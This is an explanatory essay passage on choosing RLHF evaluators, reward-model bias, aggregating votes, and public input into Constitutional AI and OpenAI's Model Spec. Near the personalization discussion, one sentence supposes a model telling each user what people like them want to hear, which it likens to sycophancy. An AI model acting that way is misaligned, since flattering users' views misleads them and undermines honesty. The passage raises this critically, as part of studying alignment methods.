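Developers normally build a reward model by taking a language model and training it further on evaluators' votes. Christian and colleagues show that some of the original model's values survive this training. They have the reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

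They found the same pattern across ten leading reward models and in the word probabilities of Gemma and Llama before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

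The narrowing is evidence that preference data pulls a reward model towards the evaluators' judgments, but it doesn't replace everything that was there before. Christian and colleagues tested only a few dimensions of value, mostly with one-word answers and small models, so 100,000 isn't a general threshold.

Pretraining also affects the finished model in a second way, because the language model starts with its own odds of giving each answer. In the earlier example, an even pool of evaluators multiplied the odds of X by about 7. If the original model gave X only 10% of the time, the finished model would give X 45% of the time, slightly less often than Y, even though most of the votes went to X.

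Reward models can also develop political leanings without political judgments from evaluators. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using four datasets and three sizes of language model. They removed the little political content they found in the data. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

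Three open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left. One of them, UltraRM, is among the seven Elle tested. The two results are compatible, since many Southerners without degrees hold left-wing views on some subjects, but they show how much a reward model's apparent politics depends on the test.

Fulay and colleagues couldn't explain the reward models' left lean. Differences in writing style might account for it in one of their datasets but not in the other three. The lean was strong on climate and labour unions, but on taxes the reward models favoured right-leaning statements.

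Pretraining alone doesn't easily explain the shift in OpenAI's models, because davinci didn't favour liberals and text-davinci-003 did. But tuning could bring out a political lean that the model acquired in pretraining but didn't show. If a language model has learned to associate accurate statements with left-leaning ones, evaluators who reward accuracy will also reinforce the lean, whatever their own politics. In that case, a more representative pool of evaluators could leave much of the bias in place.

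## Can better selection solve the problem, as the authors say?

Casper and colleagues predict that better selection and training of evaluators will fix unrepresentative pools. Better selection could make a pool more like a chosen population, but someone has to choose that population, and even a perfect sample of it has a majority that can outvote everyone else.

### What are the evaluators for?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues that the right pool of evaluators depends on which of three roles they serve. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold authority as a kind of "mini-legislature" that decides how the model should behave.

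| Role | Whom to select | Agreement checks that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would | Agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among evaluators |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither |

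Suppose a candidate prefers the minimum-wage answer that opens with lost jobs, and the researchers prefer the one that opens with higher pay. If evaluators are hired to apply the researchers' judgment, the candidate has made a mistake, and rejecting people who make many such mistakes is quality control. But if evaluators are supposed to decide the matter on the public's behalf, the company has excluded someone from representing the public for disagreeing with the researchers. Coyne calls this kind of design self-defeating.

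Coyne puts InstructGPT mainly in the first group, because OpenAI said openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. The objection to OpenAI's screening therefore depends on the premise that the evaluators should have represented someone other than OpenAI, which Casper and colleagues don't supply. Without that premise, Coyne writes, concerns about representation are "simply misplaced". That seems right about the evaluators, but the same concern then applies to the researchers, who are a smaller group and probably no more typical.

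The appropriate role depends on the question. Coyne would let a company decide its model's tone, ask knowledgeable people about drug doses, consult community standards on offensiveness, and give a representative body authority over political controversies. A developer who followed this advice would need several pools of evaluators instead of one, and a way to settle conflicts between them, which Coyne does not provide.

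The roles also explain why a diverse pool and a representative pool are different goals. Evaluators chosen to spot harms need a wide range of experience, so a group with 1% of the population might deserve far more than 1% of the places. Evaluators who hold authority get it from being a fair sample of the population, although Coyne allows that small minorities may still need some guaranteed influence.

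González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue for diversity in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* They draw on philosophers of science who hold that people's social positions affect what they notice, and that people who compare viewpoints find errors that each would miss alone. Their example is primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy focused on males until more women entered the field.

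They doubt that a panel representing the whole world is feasible, because it would require detailed knowledge of populations that nobody has studied well enough. They suggest starting with obvious criteria such as age, religion and nationality, and experimenting with pools that slightly over-represent marginalised groups. They would also exclude racist and sexist values, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for deciding what to exclude.

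Their boldest suggestion is to stop asking evaluators to be balanced. Liberals and conservatives would each judge from their own point of view, and their opposing judgments would produce balance overall. Ordinary RLHF wouldn't produce that balance. If half the evaluators rank the higher-pay answer first, a balanced answer second and the lost-jobs answer last, and the other half rank them in reverse, every head-to-head vote is a tie. The votes then give the reward model no basis for scoring the balanced answer above either one-sided answer.

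### What happens with better samples?

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much the choice of people matters. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to include some that mattered to them and some that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

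The researchers then simulated panels choosing a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from US participants recruited to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and found the model each panel rated highest. They also drew panels of 100 that were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over. For each panel, they measured how much the rest of the population liked the winning model.

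Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. All-male panels served the US sample worse than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels, however, seemed to do slightly better than representative ones for the sample as a whole, while leaving non-white people worse off. This may be because white people were the majority and a more uniform panel chose more consistently. A developer who judged panels by average satisfaction could therefore prefer the less representative one.

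No panel could have chosen a model that pleased everybody. Even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite among the four on offer, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. The experiment is limited because picking one of 21 finished models is much cruder than training a new one. Kirk and colleagues also say that their participants, all English-speaking crowdworkers, were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

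Choosing different evaluators cannot fix a lack of variety in the answers they judge. Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta found this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

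Evaluators can vote only on the answers they see. When a model generated four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one with traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing "diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

To find out how much this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge pick whichever answer best fitted a particular value, then fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. With the usual answers, the fine-tuned models expressed that value hardly more than the originals did. With deliberately varied answers, they beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. The judge behaved like a pool of evaluators who all held the same values, so even a unanimous pool would have struggled to teach those values from the usual answers. (The same judge also scored the results, and it made mistakes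 on 14–22% of a hand-labelled test set.)

The team used the varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 evaluators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. The full pool of evaluators isn't representative, but it includes 2,215 people in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Both PRISM and Community Alignment are resources for researchers, and neither team reports using its data to train a deployed model.

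### A perfect sample still has a majority

Imagine that a developer solves every problem of selection and gets a perfectly representative pool. Sixty per cent of the population prefers answer A to answer B, so 60% of the evaluators vote for A. By the formula for pooled votes, the reward gap is

d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)^10 ≈ 58. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer, it now gives A 98% of the time, even though 40% of the population wanted B.

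Better selection could still have helped here. If an unrepresentative pool had voted 60–40 for B, the model would have favoured the wrong side, and a better sample would have corrected that. But even with a better sample, the model would still have favoured the majority's preference over the minority's.

Weaker optimization wouldn't solve this. With β = 1, the model would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, regardless of who is asking. Compared with a model that nearly always gives A, this would help the minority but hurt the majority, and the average share of users who get their preferred answer would fall from about 60% to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

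This is the problem of using a single reward function for a diverse society, which Casper and colleagues label fundamental. Yet in their appendix they call the label "trivial" and describe the problem as a limitation of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF.

That reply is only half convincing. Any method that gives everyone the same answer will disappoint somebody when people want opposite things. But a method doesn't have to treat the minority's votes as noise or turn a 60–40 split into 98–2. Those are features of standard RLHF, and developers could change them without abandoning human feedback. If the conflict is unavoidable under every method, it doesn't fit the paper's definition of "fundamental" well either, because switching to another method wouldn't help.

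Casper and colleagues also call the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental. They are mostly thinking of long conversations, which take more effort to judge, but recruiting representative evaluators costs money too. Zhang and colleagues paid evaluators $28–90 an hour and had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts.

Even ten people is a small sample. If 60% of a population prefers answer A to answer B, ten randomly chosen evaluators will produce a majority for B about 17% of the time and a tie about 20% of the time. Estimating the split to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 people. A reward model doesn't need that many votes on every pair, because it also learns from similar prompts. But a developer who wants to know where groups disagree has to pay several people to judge the same answers.

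Calling this tradeoff fundamental seems too strong, since it also applies to opinion polls and elections, which people still run. "Tractable" fairly describes the narrow problem of choosing who gets into the pool, if a developer has named a population and is willing to pay, but not the broader aim of making a model that serves everyone in that population.

### Counting the votes differently

If a representative pool isn't enough, a developer can change how it combines the evaluators' preferences. Casper and colleagues recommend studying RLHF through social choice theory, which covers ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues made the same case in their 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

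The voting rule can matter as much as the voters. Suppose 100 representative evaluators rank three answers about the minimum wage:

| Evaluators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | Higher pay | Balanced | Lost jobs |
| 40 | Lost jobs | Balanced | Higher pay |
| 15 | Balanced | Higher pay | Lost jobs |

If each evaluator names one favourite, the higher-pay answer wins with 45 votes and the balanced answer comes last. If they compare answers in pairs, the balanced answer beats the higher-pay answer 55–45 and the lost-jobs answer 60–40. RLHF normally uses pairwise comparison, so the compromise would win here. But pairwise comparison doesn't record how strongly people feel, so 55 people with a slight preference outvote 45 who care a great deal. PRISM's ratings capture some of that intensity, but one person's 80 out of 100 may not mean the same as another's.

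Coyne discusses two proposals that treat evaluators as having authority. "Jury learning" (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) models every evaluator separately and lets the developer decide which groups' predicted votes count, and in what proportions. A developer could turn a pool that is 80% male into a jury that is half female without hiring anyone new. That makes it much easier to correct for an unrepresentative pool, as long as the data includes enough people from each group to predict their votes. But Gordon and colleagues designed the method for classifiers, such as detectors of toxic comments, and someone still has to choose the jury.

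Ramesh and colleagues (2024) instead give priority to the groups that the model serves worst. This protects minorities directly, but it depends heavily on which groups the developer lists, and a minority that isn't listed gets no protection. If the two listed groups are 1% of people and the other 99%, and they want opposite things equally strongly, the method pushes the model towards a compromise between them, as though the groups were the same size.

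A developer could also give different users different answers. González Barman and colleagues suggest keeping several reward functions for people with different values, and PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it so that researchers can study personalization. Personalizing answers could serve the 40% as well as the 60%. This works well for tone or level of detail, but a model that tells each user what people like them want to hear about the minimum wage is hard to distinguish from a sycophantic one.

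### Asking people for rules instead of votes

Developers can also replace many of the evaluators with AI. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which of two answers follows them better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate a constitution more easily than thousands of choices by crowdworkers.

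Humans still influence Constitutional AI. Casper and colleagues point out that people write the AI's instructions and that the AI learned from human text. They also cite experiments in which humans disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. But the method changes the selection problem, since a developer must now decide who writes the principles.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, gave part of that job to the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match the sample by race, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Removing duplicates and unsuitable entries left 275 proposals.

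To choose among them, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement. The lowest score that made the final list was about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, but this scoring is stricter than a simple majority vote. A statement backed by 90% of the larger group (708 people) and 10% of the smaller one (386 people) would have 62% support overall but a score of only 0.09. But a minority too small to form its own group can't block a statement this way, and the process leaves out rules that divide the public.

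Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well on language and maths. On political surveys, its answers matched those of every ideological group 2–3 points less closely than the other model's did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public's agreement on impartiality seems to have made the model less representative of people's political views.

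Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so the public's constitution replaced only some of the evaluators' influence. Anthropic trained the Claude 3 models with Constitutional AI, according to its *Model Card Claude 3*, but added only one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI tried a different approach with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

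The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The reasoning model had already learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to those of the participants regardless of the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it didn't ask participants whether they approved of the changes it inferred from their rankings.

OpenAI adopted some of those changes for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. The adopted changes could affect deployed models, because OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training. But in Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion and had no authority, since OpenAI remained free to overrule them. Anthropic was just as free to take one principle from its public constitution and leave the others. Coyne warns that a company can seem to hand over responsibility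 to the public in this way while keeping most of the control.

Written principles also need interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that a rule such as fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could produce different rankings depending on which model applies it. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 may leave even more to the model's interpretation, because it replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. Even if a representative assembly wrote the whole document, the model's interpretation would still depend on habits from pretraining and from earlier evaluators.
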